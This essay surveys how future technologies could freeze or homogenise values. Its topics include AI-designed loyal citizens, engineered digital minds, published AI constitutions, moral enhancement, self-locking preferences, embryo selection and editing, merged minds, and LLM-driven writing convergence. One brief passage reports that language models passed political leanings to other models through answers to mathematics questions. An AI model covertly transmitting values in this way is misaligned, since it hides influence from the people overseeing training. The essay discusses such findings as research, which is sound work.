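In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill considers it much more likely that the citizens of a future dictatorship would be designed to sincerely support their leader than that they would secretly hate the regime, as people often imagine. Such a regime would not need secret police, because a ruler who was certain that nobody would ever rebel would have no reason to watch anyone.

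Testing a mind for every situation is hard, so a ruler is unlikely to be certain that it will always behave as designed. A cautious ruler would probably keep some surveillance, at least for the first few generations. But even a mostly reliable design would make rebellion harder, because a rebel needs allies and would find very few.

Designing citizens to approve of their government would also make their approval worthless as evidence that the government is good. Suppose a government is equally likely to be good or bad, and that 90% of citizens would approve of a good one and 30% of a bad one. If a citizen picked at random approves, the probability that the government is good rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If all citizens are designed to approve of either kind, the probability stays at 50% however many we ask. Elections and opinion polls could continue, but nobody could use them to find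 out whether the government was bad.

### Preferences for digital minds

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest that giving an AI specific motivations is not wrong in general, although some ways of doing it may be. They want designers to create minds that are likely to approve of having been created. They add that approval is not enough, because a designer could make a miserable mind that was glad to exist. They also say designers should avoid creating minds whose preferences conflict strongly with everyone else's, and that this matters more for minds with more power.

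In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom ask whether engineering a mind's inclinations is wrong in itself, even when the result is good. They accept that many people would object to parents who engineered a child's inclinations in detail, citing Habermas, but they see two differences for digital minds. Human parents can leave a child's genes to chance, while a programmer may have no such default and has to train the system towards some objective. An engineered human might also have deeper inclinations that conflict with the engineered ones. For example, a daughter might feel so guilty about disappointing her parents that she sacrifices too much. A digital mind might be more unified, with no suppressed inclinations.

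Because AIs have no default values, there is good reason to stop asking whether developers should choose values at all, but developers still have to decide how specific to be. They would be choosing values whether they trained an AI to care about honesty and listen to objections or to support one political party for ever. Inner unity is a more doubtful advantage. It would spare the mind a painful conflict, but people often discover through such conflicts that they no longer believe what their parents taught them.

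Shulman and Bostrom also discuss how humans could keep their property and rights once digital minds outnumber them. One approach they mention is to create a large majority of digital minds who live well, want to preserve this arrangement and design their successors to want the same. This approach has a far kinder purpose than the dictatorship MacAskill describes, but it would work in much the same way. If the arrangement were unjust to the digital minds, they would be badly placed to notice.

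This issue is more urgent if digital minds can vote. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society has to regulate their production or give up one person, one vote. If it did neither, a party could manufacture ten million loyal voters instead of persuading existing ones.

### Published documents on AI character

Some developers now publish the values they want their AI to have. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a new constitution for its Claude models. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) describes an 84-page document written mainly for Claude itself, which "both expresses and shapes who Claude is". During training, Claude uses the constitution's principles to criticise and revise its own answers (Fortune, 2026). A spokesperson told Fortune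 that to show good judgement in new situations, models need to understand why the company wants them to behave in certain ways.

The constitution has already changed once. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic published the first version in May 2023 and replaced it partly because Claude applied it poorly to situations it did not cover. Anyone who writes binding rules for the future faces the same problem. Anthropic expects further changes and, according to TechInformed, calls the constitution a "living document", promises to keep the current version on its website and plans to continue asking outside experts for comments. OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, and has revised it several times since 2024.

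Both documents therefore allow for revision, unlike the permanently enforced constitution that MacAskill imagines. Outsiders can read the published documents and comment on them, but the companies decide what to revise. Lawfare contrasts the constitution with system prompts, which are mostly dry technical instructions that can change rapidly and that most other developers keep private. Easy revision is also risky, because whoever gained control of a developer could rewrite the values of its next model. Requiring public notice and a delay would make a sudden change harder without ruling out a considered one.

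Giving Claude reasons makes its training a little more like upbringing as Habermas understood it. A model that has learned the reasons for its principles may notice when following one would have results its writers did not intend. However, the same training also affects how the model responds to those reasons, so its agreement is only weak evidence that they are good. The documents describe what developers want, but training may produce something else.

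### Hanson's case for letting descendants differ

Robin Hanson thinks we should worry much less about what our successors value. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that AI systems will be our descendants, not rivals from elsewhere. He uses "genes" to mean whatever shapes our own and our descendants' behaviour, and says that for at least ten thousand years most of this has been culture rather than DNA. He argues that developers are giving AI our taste for music, friendship, law and liberty because they want it to live among us, and that it will tend to pass these on to the AI systems it helps to build. Hanson considers it an evolutionary mistake to fear such descendants because they are strange.

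He compares it to forbidding anyone to leave Earth because people in space might one day outnumber those who stayed behind. No space people exist yet, so nobody has a reason to take Earth's side against them. In his view, demanding that AI be fully "aligned" amounts to demanding permanent mind control.

*2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”* argues that worries about our descendants' values depend little on how artificial those descendants are. Our biological great-grandchildren may also have values we would dislike, and few people think this entitles us to control their minds. This is a fair challenge to anyone who wants to fix the values of AI but would be horrified by doing the same to children.

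The argument from evolution is weaker. Natural selection favours caring about one's descendants, but this does not show that whatever they come to value will be good. AI values could also lie far outside the human range, while our great-grandchildren will at least have human brains. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* recounts an exchange between Hanson and someone called Katja, who accepts that tastes in food may change but does not want to lose the underlying wish to enjoy eating. When she gives the example of AI systems that just want to make a profit, Hanson answers that people already want profit. But people also want other things, and Katja was worried about minds that want only profit.

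Hanson himself expects competition among uploads to weaken their interest in art and parenting. If competition has the same effect on AI, the tastes it inherits from us may not last many generations. He has a good case against insisting that descendants share all our values, but that case depends on their inheriting some of them, including the love of inquiry and liberty that would let them choose well for themselves.

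### Drugs for altruism, or better reasoning

A society could also try to improve the morals of people already alive. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued for this in a 2008 paper and in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They observe that it is easier to harm people than to help them. Almost anyone with a car could kill several people, but few of us ever get the chance to save as many. Technology keeps increasing the harm one person can do, while human altruism evolved in small groups and responds poorly to strangers, large numbers and distant dangers. Making people cleverer would put dangerous technology within reach of more of them. Persson and Savulescu therefore wanted research into drugs or genetic changes that could strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, alongside ordinary moral education.

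There is little evidence that people can use drugs to choose their future values. In a 2005 experiment, people who took the hormone oxytocin as a nasal spray trusted strangers with more money. A larger replication in 2020 found no such effect overall.

The treatment would also have to reach nearly everyone. Suppose a million people could each cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. The chance that at least one of them does is 63%. If a perfect treatment reached 90% of them, the risk would fall to about 10%, and reducing it to 1% would require treating 99%. The people who most needed the treatment would be the least likely to volunteer. Persson and Savulescu recognized this problem and suggested in 2008 that a safe and effective treatment should be compulsory. One authority would then choose everybody's motives, much as Lewis's planners would.

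The bioethicist John Harris objected in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that there is no virtue in doing what one must, and that people need the "freedom to fall." Persson and Savulescu replied that naturally kind people are not less free than others, so becoming kind through treatment need not make people less free. They also imagined a "God Machine" that reads everyone's thoughts and changes the mind of anyone about to commit murder. This would take away some freedom, but they thought preventing terrible harm could be worth the loss.

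Their reply about kind people is a good one, but Harris had another argument that bears more directly on lock-in. He pointed out that the dispositions that lead people to do wrong are often ones that a moral life requires. Anger causes many murders, but it also moves people to resist cruelty. Anyone who weakened it would have to predict correctly how much anger the world will need.

G. Owen Schaefer developed this kind of worry in *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement* (2015). He distinguished direct enhancement, which gives people particular beliefs, motives or behaviour, from indirect enhancement, which makes them better at working out for themselves what is right, for instance by improving their logic, knowledge of the facts or understanding of how others feel. Schaefer followed John Stuart Mill in arguing that societies need moral disagreement to discover their mistakes. Widespread direct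 enhancement would suppress that disagreement, even if the people in charge meant well. In 1800, a well-meaning government with a drug for direct enhancement might have used it to make servants more obedient and wives more submissive, and the people best able to object would no longer have wanted to.

Better reasoning could also reduce disagreement if it led people to the same conclusions, but they could still give their reasons, and somebody with a new objection could reopen the question. Direct and indirect enhancement are not perfectly distinct, because designers of indirect enhancement have to decide what counts as reasoning well about morality, and whether sympathy is part of it. Better reasoning would also do little to stop Persson and Savulescu's lone attacker, who may reason very well. Schaefer's approach protects a society's ability to correct itself but leaves it more exposed to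 people who want to destroy it.

### Preferences that protect themselves

People might use the same methods on themselves. We can now change our own values only clumsily, by finding new friends, reading different things, meditating or taking drugs. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill expects digital people to be able to change theirs precisely, because their values would be somewhere in their code or neural weights, which they could edit if they understood them well enough. He thinks biological people might eventually be able to do this too. Bostrom and Shulman think such changes could help people break addictions, keep difficult promises and learn to enjoy life more.

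The danger arises because people judge each proposed change by the preferences they have at the time. A smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes would take a pill that removed the craving. MacAskill describes someone who changes her own preferences so that she wants to obey a religious teacher and wants to keep wanting this. She makes the change based on her original preferences, but she would judge any proposal to undo it by her new ones, so she would always refuse. Even if she misjudged what obedience would be like, she will no longer want to correct the mistake.

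Beliefs can become permanent in a similar way. MacAskill imagines a zealot who chooses to be completely certain that a religion is true. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, a belief with a probability of 100% stays at 100% whatever the zealot learns. At 99.9%, strong enough evidence could still change the zealot's mind.

Social pressure could spread the practice of editing one's own values beyond a few fanatics, who would not change a society much by themselves. MacAskill suggests that extremists might do it to prove their loyalty, and that ordinary people might feel obliged to adopt an unshakeable horror of whatever their community condemns. Bostrom and Shulman write that pressure could also come from employers, families and governments, and they fear that rival factions could push each other into ever more extreme commitments.

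The sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model (1978) shows how quickly self-editing could spread through a political party. In a party of 100, one member might edit herself whatever the others do, another once one person has, a third once two have, and so on. All 100 would end up editing themselves, although most would have preferred that nobody did. If the second member had waited for two others instead of one, only the first would have edited herself, so the outcome can depend on a single person. Enthusiasm in ordinary politics can fade as people lose interest, but here it could not, because each member would have given up the wish to leave.

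### Safety pacts

Bostrom proposed a remedy in a footnote to his 2004 paper on human evolution. Before changing yourself, you make a "safety pact", which gives people you trust the power to reverse the change if they believe it has altered you in a way you would not have approved of beforehand. An upload could appoint a copy of itself, which would stay unchanged, watch the changed version and be able to undo the change within an agreed period. Bostrom and Shulman's safeguards include a similar procedure, in which earlier saved states of a digital mind approve or veto changes after seeing their effects.

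A pact that lets an earlier copy object to a change works well against honest mistakes. If a woman makes herself more ambitious and then stops caring about her children, her earlier copy will object even though she no longer minds. The pact helps less against social pressure, because a copy made just before the change belongs to the same party and has the same reasons to prove its loyalty. A trusted outsider would be a better choice, if the party allowed one. A zealot who wants to stay certain forever has no reason to sign such a pact unless the law requires it.

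Many small changes could also defeat a pact. If a copy made just before each change reviews that change, every step may look harmless even though the original would have been appalled by the result. An older copy should therefore review the accumulated changes from time to time. But the older the copy, the more real improvements it will reject. A slaveholder might increase his capacity for sympathy and then free his slaves. If his earlier copy cared mainly about his fortune, it would reverse the change, and by Bostrom's test it would be right to do so. Reversal would also mean altering the mind of a man who now objects, for the sake of an earlier self who exists only as a copy.

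Using the veto sparingly could limit this problem. Bostrom and Shulman are especially worried about early, permanent changes that remove the will to reverse them. If a pact covered only those changes, the former slaveholder could keep his new sympathy, since he could still listen to arguments against it. The copy would step in only if he tried to make himself unable to reconsider. It might find such a change hard to recognise if the changed mind still claimed to be open to argument.

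## Genetic and bodily enhancement and whether private choices make people more alike

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "genetic supermarket" in which parents order traits for their children within certain moral limits. He liked the idea because it "involves no centralized decision fixing the future of human type(s)". According to *Enhancing the collectivist critique*, Nozick would still let the state protect the sex ratio and other essential balances in the gene pool. He evidently saw that parents' choices might upset a balance they all relied on.

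In *Stocking the Genetic Supermarket*, Gyngell and Douglas (2014) argue that letting parents choose their children's genes could create collective action problems, in which people who each act sensibly leave everyone worse off. This could happen even if every couple simply wants its own child to live well.

Gyngell and Douglas's first example is height. Tall people earn more on average and are more likely to have a long-term partner, but the advantage comes from being taller than others. If every couple made their child ten centimetres taller, no child would gain an advantage, and all of them would need more food and bigger cars. A couple that refused would have a child who was short by comparison. Gyngell and Douglas expect parents to stop adding height at some point, because extreme height strains the heart. They also note that height does not seem to make women happier after accounting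 for health and income.

A race of this kind wastes money, but it doesn't necessarily make people more alike, because adding the same amount to everyone leaves the differences between them unchanged. Treatments for people at one end of the range do reduce variety. In 2003, American regulators approved growth hormone for healthy children whose height puts them in the shortest 1.2% for their age. Treated children move closer to average height, and other children become the shortest among their peers.

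### Traits that are useful when rare

Immunity is a more serious case. Gyngell and Douglas cite evidence that one variant of a gene called DARC protects against malaria but makes people more susceptible to HIV. Where HIV is more common than malaria, each couple would choose the variant without this protection. If they all did, a malaria epidemic could make so many people ill at once that hospitals and food supplies broke down. A population with both variants would have milder epidemics of both diseases.

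However, couples would have a reason to stop choosing the popular variant as it spread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people with the variant that protects against HIV face a malaria risk of 6% multiplied by their share of the population, and everyone else faces an HIV risk of 10% multiplied by theirs. When 62.5% of people have the variant, both risks are 3.75%, and no couple could do better by switching. This mixture also has the lowest average risk. If everyone had the variant, they would all face a 6% risk of malaria.

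So private choice can preserve variety when people with the rarer type benefit from it themselves. It would do so imperfectly, because parents choose for a world twenty years ahead, and a whole generation might pick the same variant before anyone noticed the effect on malaria. It also gives no protection against diseases that do not exist yet. For example, He Jiankui edited twins to try to imitate a form of the CCR5 gene that gives resistance to HIV, but Gyngell and Douglas warn that this form might leave people more vulnerable to future infections.

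Private choice works much less well when the benefits of a rare trait go to other people. Extroverts tend to be happier than introverts, so parents who wanted happy children would choose extroversion. But introverts may approach problems differently, and everyone benefits from the solutions. In *Great minds think different*, Anomaly, Gyngell and Savulescu (2019) give the example of Apple, which needed both the introverted engineer Steve Wozniak and the showman Steve Jobs. They also cite research in which varied groups solved complex problems better than groups of more able people who thought alike. Extending this finding from small groups to the genes of a whole society is mostly conjecture. Anomaly and colleagues add that too much disagreement about values can destroy trust.

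Parents' incentives could preserve differences in compassion that most people would prefer to lose. If nearly all children were born very compassionate, a selfish child could take advantage of the others, so some couples might want to have a selfish child.

### Choosing the best of five embryos

The effect of embryo selection on variety can be worked out roughly. Suppose every couple makes five embryos, tests them all with the same polygenic score and has the child with the highest. Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, model an embryo's score as the sum of two parts. One is the average of the parents' scores, which all five embryos share. The other depends on which of the parents' genes each embryo happens to inherit. If people choose partners without regard to the score, each part supplies half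 of the variance in scores. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.)

Picking an embryo changes only the second part. The highest of five random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean. It also varies less than a single draw, with a variance of 0.448 instead of 1. In units of the original population's scores, the next generation has

mean = √0.5 × 1.163 ≈ 0.82

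variance = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.448 ≈ 0.72

The mean score therefore rises by 0.82 standard deviations, and the variance falls by 28%. The trait itself changes much less, because the score predicts it poorly. If the score explains a share r² of the trait's variance, the trait's mean rises by 0.82 × r standard deviations and its variance falls by a fraction 0.28 × r². The table gives the results for a score that explains 10%.

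| Embryos per couple | Rise in mean score (standard deviations) | Variance of score that remains | Rise in trait's mean (standard deviations) | Fall in trait's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 84% | 0.13 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 0.82 | 72% | 0.26 | 2.8% |
| 10 | 1.09 | 67% | 0.34 | 3.3% |

Lencz and colleagues wrote that 10% was then about the upper limit for most diseases, and cited a suggestion that 30% is the most we can realistically expect in the foreseeable future. At 30%, choosing among five embryos would raise the trait's mean by 0.45 standard deviations and cut its variance by about 8%.

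The loss would also be largely reversible. When a score adds up thousands of small effects, each generation's reshuffling of genes creates new differences between siblings. If couples stopped selecting, half of the lost variance would return in the next generation. If they kept selecting, the score's variance would level off at about 45% of the original, at least until some of the genetic variants became rare.

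But a small fall in variance can come with a large change at the extremes. If the trait's mean moved 0.26 standard deviations towards extroversion, the share of people as introverted as today's most introverted tenth would fall from 10% to about 6% in the next generation, while the share of equally strong extroverts would rise from 10% to 15%. Strong introverts would be much scarcer, even though people would differ from one another almost as much as before.

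All these figures assume that every couple uses IVF, gets five embryos that could each become a child, and wants the same thing. If only half of couples selected, and they were otherwise like the rest, the variance of scores would rise by 3%, because selection would separate the two groups' average scores. The variance would stay above its original level until about 59% of couples were selecting. If half of all couples chose the highest score and half the lowest, the variance would rise by 40%.

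Real embryos may also give parents less to choose from than the model predicts. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a 2026 study of breast cancer scores, found that the embryo with the best score and the one that looked healthiest typically differed by only 10–12 points in score ranking. If those are percentile points, the model predicts a gap that size for couples with two embryos and about twice that for couples with five. The study also reports that scores work less well within families than in the general population. For now, embryo selection can therefore do little to make people more alike.

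### Editing ten variants

Editing embryos could change people far more than selecting among them. In *Heritable polygenic editing*, Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) calculated what would happen if doctors could safely change up to ten DNA variants in an embryo, choosing those expected to affect a disease most.

| Disease | Lifetime risk without editing | Predicted risk after ten edits |
|---|---|---|
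| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 0.1% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | under 0.6% |
| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% |
| Major depression | 15% | 9% |

Some of the predicted effects are so large because some protective variants are rare. Editing could give every child two copies of such a variant, even if neither parent carried it.

Everyone with the same ten edits would be identical at those ten places in the genome. Visscher and colleagues consider fears about lost diversity mostly unfounded, because tens of thousands of places influence the traits they studied and nearly all of them would still vary. This is convincing about diversity in general but less so about immunity, where a single shared variant can expose everyone to the same infection. Visscher and colleagues respond that modern societies fight epidemics with medicine rather than genetic variety. But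 Gyngell, who helped write both this paper and the earlier warning about immune genes, had already pointed out in the earlier one that resistance to antibiotics could make inherited immunity more important again.

Carmi, Greely and Mitchell (2025) replied in the same issue of *Nature* with *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven*. They accept that the reductions are possible in theory but think the risks are considerable and the benefits uncertain. Carmi also worked on the embryo selection model. The Center for Genetics and Society, in *Briefly Noted*, criticized the reply for not mentioning eugenics. Visscher and colleagues acknowledge many of the scientific problems. They assumed that the variants they picked cause the diseases, when most may only be markers for a cause nearby. If the top two variants for coronary artery disease were misidentified, the predicted risk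 would fall about tenfold instead of 32-fold. Edits can also change the wrong part of the genome, and a variant that prevents one disease may cause another.

Press reports overstated the result. The New World described a 50-fold reduction in diabetes "in the population", but the figure applies only to people with edited genomes. If 1% of people had the edits, the overall rate would fall from 10% to 9.9%.

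Visscher and colleagues thought editing on this scale might be about 30 years away, but commercial interest may have grown faster than they expected. A biologist at one embryo-editing company told Undark (2026) that nobody seemed to want to take the technology towards clinics until several companies appeared in 2025. Dieter Egli's group has since used base editing, a more precise method, in human embryos, though The Hastings Center's *Off Target* argues that news coverage made the technique look safer than the evidence supports. Smith and Hunt's *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (2026) opposes any use of heritable editing for at least ten years.

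### What parents say they want and what they choose

People in different countries agree about disease much more than about enhancement. In a Pew Research Center survey of 20 countries and territories, published in 2020, a median of 70% thought it appropriate to edit a baby's genes to treat a serious disease present at birth. A median of 14% thought it appropriate to make a baby more intelligent, but Visscher and colleagues note that 64% did in India, far more than in any other country. If laws followed these opinions, some countries might allow editing for intelligence while others did not, and differences between countries would grow. Visscher and colleagues also expect pressure toward similarity, because governments may allow enhancement for fear of falling behind.

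In *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, Cohn, Barlevy and Lázaro-Muñoz (2026) report a survey of Americans. About a third of respondents would consider IVF just to screen their embryos, but more than 90% were concerned that screening would encourage eugenic thinking.

Real choices are better evidence than surveys, and the fullest record is of parents choosing their children's sex. Many couples in South Korea wanted sons and used ultrasound and abortion to get them, and in 1990 about 116 boys were born for every 100 girls. The ratio had returned to normal by about 2007, as attitudes towards daughters changed. The parents' shared preference skewed births only while it lasted, but the generation born in those years had to live with the imbalance.

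In a survey of American fertility clinics that Baruch, Kaufman and Hudson published in 2008, 42% of the clinics that tested embryos had let parents choose a child's sex for non-medical reasons, and 3% had helped parents select an embryo with a disability. These figures are old, and they show how many clinics had done this, not how many parents chose it. Parents' choices about Down's syndrome can be nearly unanimous. In Denmark, which offers screening to every pregnant woman, more than 95% of those who learn that the fetus has the condition end the pregnancy.

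Parents with different ideals could still make similar choices if they buy the same embryo ranking. Cohn and colleagues describe companies that combine the risks of many diseases into one overall health score, partly because parents struggle to weigh ten or twenty separate risks. A few parents were so overwhelmed that they transferred no embryo, and Belgian patients in one study wanted professionals to choose for them. If most clinics adopted one company's formula, a few programmers' judgement about which diseases matter most could affect millions of births. That would be fairly close to the centralised decision that Nozick hoped to avoid.

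### Deafness, autism and the interests of the child

Some people would regret the disappearance of conditions that doctors treat as defects. Many deaf people who sign see themselves as a linguistic minority and write "Deaf" with a capital letter. In their view, deafness is hard largely because hearing people arrange the world for themselves. In 2002 an American couple, Sharon Duchesneau and Candy McCullough, drew wide criticism for asking a deaf friend to donate sperm in the hope of having a deaf child.

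Deafness becomes harder to live with as it gets rarer, because fewer signers means fewer schools, interpreters and friends. Lacking immunity to a disease, by contrast, becomes less risky as more people are immune. More than nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, so people who may never have met a signing community will largely decide whether it survives. Each couple that avoids having a deaf child gives the next couple a slightly stronger reason to do the same, so a community with its own language could disappear without anyone wanting to end it.

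Advocates of neurodiversity similarly regard autism and related conditions as natural variations in how minds work. Anomaly and colleagues suggest that some of the genes that contribute to autism may also contribute to ability in engineering and mathematics. One article that Cohn and colleagues reviewed warns that selecting against bipolar disorder or autism might also select against creativity or academic achievement, because these traits share genetic variants. Both arguments depend on what autistic people do for everyone else. People who value their own way of experiencing the world have a further reason for wanting such minds to continue, and that reason would be just as good if those minds had no special usefulness to others.

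The usual reply appeals to the child's interests. Under Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, parents should have the child who can expect the best life. A hearing child of Deaf parents can grow up signing and belong to both the Deaf and hearing communities, but a deaf child cannot choose to hear. It also seems unfair to give a child a lasting disadvantage to maintain a culture's numbers. This reply is strongest for conditions such as Tay-Sachs disease, which kills in early childhood and which nobody defends as a way of life. Autism is harder to judge because some autistic people live independently and others need constant care.

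Embryo selection, however, raises a problem of identity for the reply. A deaf child whose parents picked a deaf embryo would not otherwise have existed, so it is hard to say that they made her worse off. By the same reasoning, *Reasons and Reproduction* argues that selecting an embryo without a disorder is never foreseeably better for the person who results. Editing is different if the same child could have lived with or without the condition, so the child's interests count more clearly against editing an embryo to be deaf than against choosing a deaf one. The philosopher Robert Sparrow doubts that this difference would hold in practice, since a clinic would probably edit several embryos and keep the best.

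Disabled people also fear that screening will bring more stigma and less support as their numbers fall. Visscher and colleagues give a counterexample from Cyprus, where screening reduced the number of babies born with the blood disease beta-thalassaemia and left more resources for existing patients. But the example does little to reassure Deaf people, because signers need other signers, while a patient who needs transfusions may be better off when fewer others need them.

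### Restrictions on the supermarket

Gyngell and Douglas think a government could in principle restrict choices that cause a collective action problem. They reject the claim that parents have an unlimited right to shape their children, since most people accept compulsory schooling. They also reject John Harris's rule that only "real and present" harms justify limits on reproductive freedom, because a government may stop parents from giving a child a poison that kills in 1% of cases, or one that acts years later.

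Gyngell and Douglas argue that restricting a couple's genetic choice can be fair even if that choice alone makes almost no difference. They adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a thousand people each press a button and together torture someone, although no single press makes a noticeable difference. A government would surely be justified in stopping them. Gyngell and Douglas concede that a government may never have enough evidence to justify intervening against a particular genetic choice. This seems right for introversion, because nobody knows how many introverts a society needs.

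Anomaly and colleagues are warier of governments. They think the best mix of personalities would be nearly impossible to discover or achieve, and that detailed rules would favour rich people who can travel or use a black market. They prefer a few simple laws that apply to everyone, along with social norms and local experiments. But they reject leaving everything to chance, because natural selection does not optimise for human well-being and they see no reason to think it produced the best mix.

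One country's rules can also undermine another's. *Germline genome modification through novel political, ethical, and social lenses* points out that a country without strong preferences for boys or girls could safely allow sex selection, but couples might then travel there from countries that had banned it for good reason. A government could protect variety by deciding how many people of each type there should be, but this would give one authority control over that variety. Banning only the few choices that clearly endanger others, such as giving nearly everyone the same immune genes, would give the government much less control.

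### Children who go out of date

Sparrow expects enhancement to divide people by age. In *Yesterday's child* (Sparrow, 2019), he argues that if genetic enhancements improve quickly, each generation's enhancements will soon be obsolete. Children conceived in 2035 would have better ones than children conceived in 2030, but worse ones than children conceived in 2040. Nobody could update their enhancements later, because the changes have to be made in the embryo. Employers would favor each new cohort for a few years and then prefer the next, and the date of a person's enhancement would mark their social rank. Parents who had paid for the best genes available would watch their child fall behind by the standards they had chosen. In *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (Sparrow, 2015), he calls this an "enhanced rat race".

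The argument does not rule out people of the same age becoming more alike. Children born in the same year might have very similar enhancements and still differ sharply from those born ten years earlier. Sparrow also thinks that people would come to measure progress in enhancement on a single scale, which would weaken their sense that there are many good ways to live. People's views about the purpose of their bodies and minds could then become less diverse even as those bodies and minds became more varied.

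Bioethics Today's *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative* objects that all this depends on speculation about rapid progress. Sparrow is also sceptical about rapid progress, but replies that without it enhancement will not be a realistic prospect for decades, so enthusiasts have to assume it. One way to estimate how fast progress would need to be is to compare one random person from each of two cohorts. Suppose embryo scores improved from explaining 10% of the variation in a trait to explaining 30%. With five embryos per couple, the later cohort's average would be 0.19 standard deviations higher, and the person from that cohort would score higher on the trait in about 55% of comparisons. With a gap of one standard deviation, the figure would be 76%, and with three it would be 98%.

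Average IQ scores rose by about three points, or 0.2 standard deviations, per decade in many countries during the twentieth century, and this did not make older workers unemployable. Embryo selection is therefore unlikely to make anyone obsolete. Gene editing could, if it changed mental abilities as much as Visscher and colleagues predict it would change cholesterol. They predict that five edits would lower average cholesterol by about five standard deviations, but they do not show that any such edits exist for intelligence. If doctors learned to edit adults' cells as effectively, people could also update their genes, and Sparrow's cohorts would no longer be limited to the enhancements available when they were born.

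Differences within a cohort may appear sooner, because not everyone will be able to pay for editing. Visscher and colleagues calculate that editing would make the risk of disease more unequal until more than half the population had edited genomes. If access stayed limited to the rich, the gap could last for generations.

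## Brain–computer links, merged minds and shared thinking tools

Links between brains and machines could make adults more alike, because people who share memories or rely on the same software draw on the same material when they think. More than a billion people have already adopted one kind of shared software, large language models, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026).

### From implant to merged mind

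*Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) describes how two people could gradually become one mind. Each would first get an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain's outer layer (the cortex). It would work with the rest of the brain as closely as the brain's two halves work with each other. The brain and the exocortex would each have to learn from experience what the other's signals meant, which would take at least days and more likely months or years.

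As people used an exocortex, some of their memories and thinking would move onto it. They probably wouldn't notice, because nobody can feel where in the brain a thought takes place. If the biological cortex failed with age, the exocortex could take over its work. This would be a slow form of uploading, although the rest of the brain would need replacing too.

Two people could then connect their exocortices. A light connection might let them exchange images, tastes or abstract ideas much faster than by talking. They could also copy memories and skills while remaining separate people. If they merged fully, each could consciously recall whatever the other knew, and they might share a single stream of thought. Sotala and Valpola give the example of an economist and a physicist who merge and notice a connection between their subjects that neither would have known to ask about.

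The proposal makes three assumptions about the brain. The first is that the whole cortex handles every kind of information in roughly the same way, so engineers would have only one method to copy. Neuroscientists disagree about this, but people who receive camera images as touches on the tongue begin to experience them as sight. The second is that attention works by competition, in which areas of the cortex support one another's interpretations and the one with the most support wins. An exocortex that followed the same rule could take part. The third is that the cortex can move knowledge from one place to another, as it seems to do when it stores long-term memories.

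The number of connections needed is a more obvious obstacle. Between 200 and 250 million nerve fibres join the two halves of the brain, and Sotala and Valpola think that merging two minds would probably take millions of connections at least. In 2006, a paralysed man controlled a robotic hand through 96 electrodes, and Neuralink's first human implant had 1,024. At that rate of growth, implants would reach a million electrodes in the 2070s, though two devices are a poor basis for a forecast. None of today's implants for hearing, movement or speech can carry a memory or an opinion from one person to another.

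### Fewer independent judgements

Merging minds could reduce the number of independent judgements even if nobody imposed a view. Two people who fully merged would give one opinion instead of two. People who only copied each other's memories would also copy any mistakes in them. And if attention works by competition, a merged mind might suppress a minority interpretation before putting it into words, whereas two separate people could have argued about it.

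A standard formula shows how costly shared errors can be. Let n people estimate some quantity, and let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

people whose errors are independent. If ρ is 0.1, a thousand people are worth about ten independent ones, and so are a million.

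Sotala and Valpola suggest that uploads who don't mind losing their separate identities could cooperate better than others and eventually outnumber them. Goals that combine easily would then spread. For example, someone devoted to Finland's economic interests could merge more easily with someone devoted to Sweden's than with someone devoted to Uganda's. But many people would refuse to merge because they wanted privacy, held incompatible beliefs or feared that an enemy had built the other mind as a saboteur. Several large blocs therefore seem more likely than one universal mind.

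These blocs could still disagree about what to do. Sotala and Valpola imagine groups that share nearly all their knowledge and differ only in their ultimate goals. This would require copying memories without copying values, and they leave open whether that is possible. It may be difficult, since the language models trained on opinion polls passed on their political leanings through answers to mathematics questions.

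### Writing with the same assistant

Nobody can yet test merged brains, but researchers can test people who use the same AI. Most studies convert each text into a long list of numbers, known as an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They then compare two lists, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

similarity = a · b / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, and with many embeddings it is close to 0 for unrelated texts.

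Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans for *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. Each participant wrote in English about a favourite food, festival and public figure, then an email asking a boss for leave. Of the participants, 65 were randomly assigned to receive autocomplete suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. Texts by people from the same country were also more alike with AI, by 0.26 standard deviations among Indians and 0.33 among Americans.

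The Indians' writing changed more than the Americans'. When only the Indians had AI, the two groups' texts became more similar by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 0.12 when only the Americans had it. A program trained to guess the writer's country was right 90.6% of the time when the writers had no AI and 83.5% when they did. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. The AI's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals.

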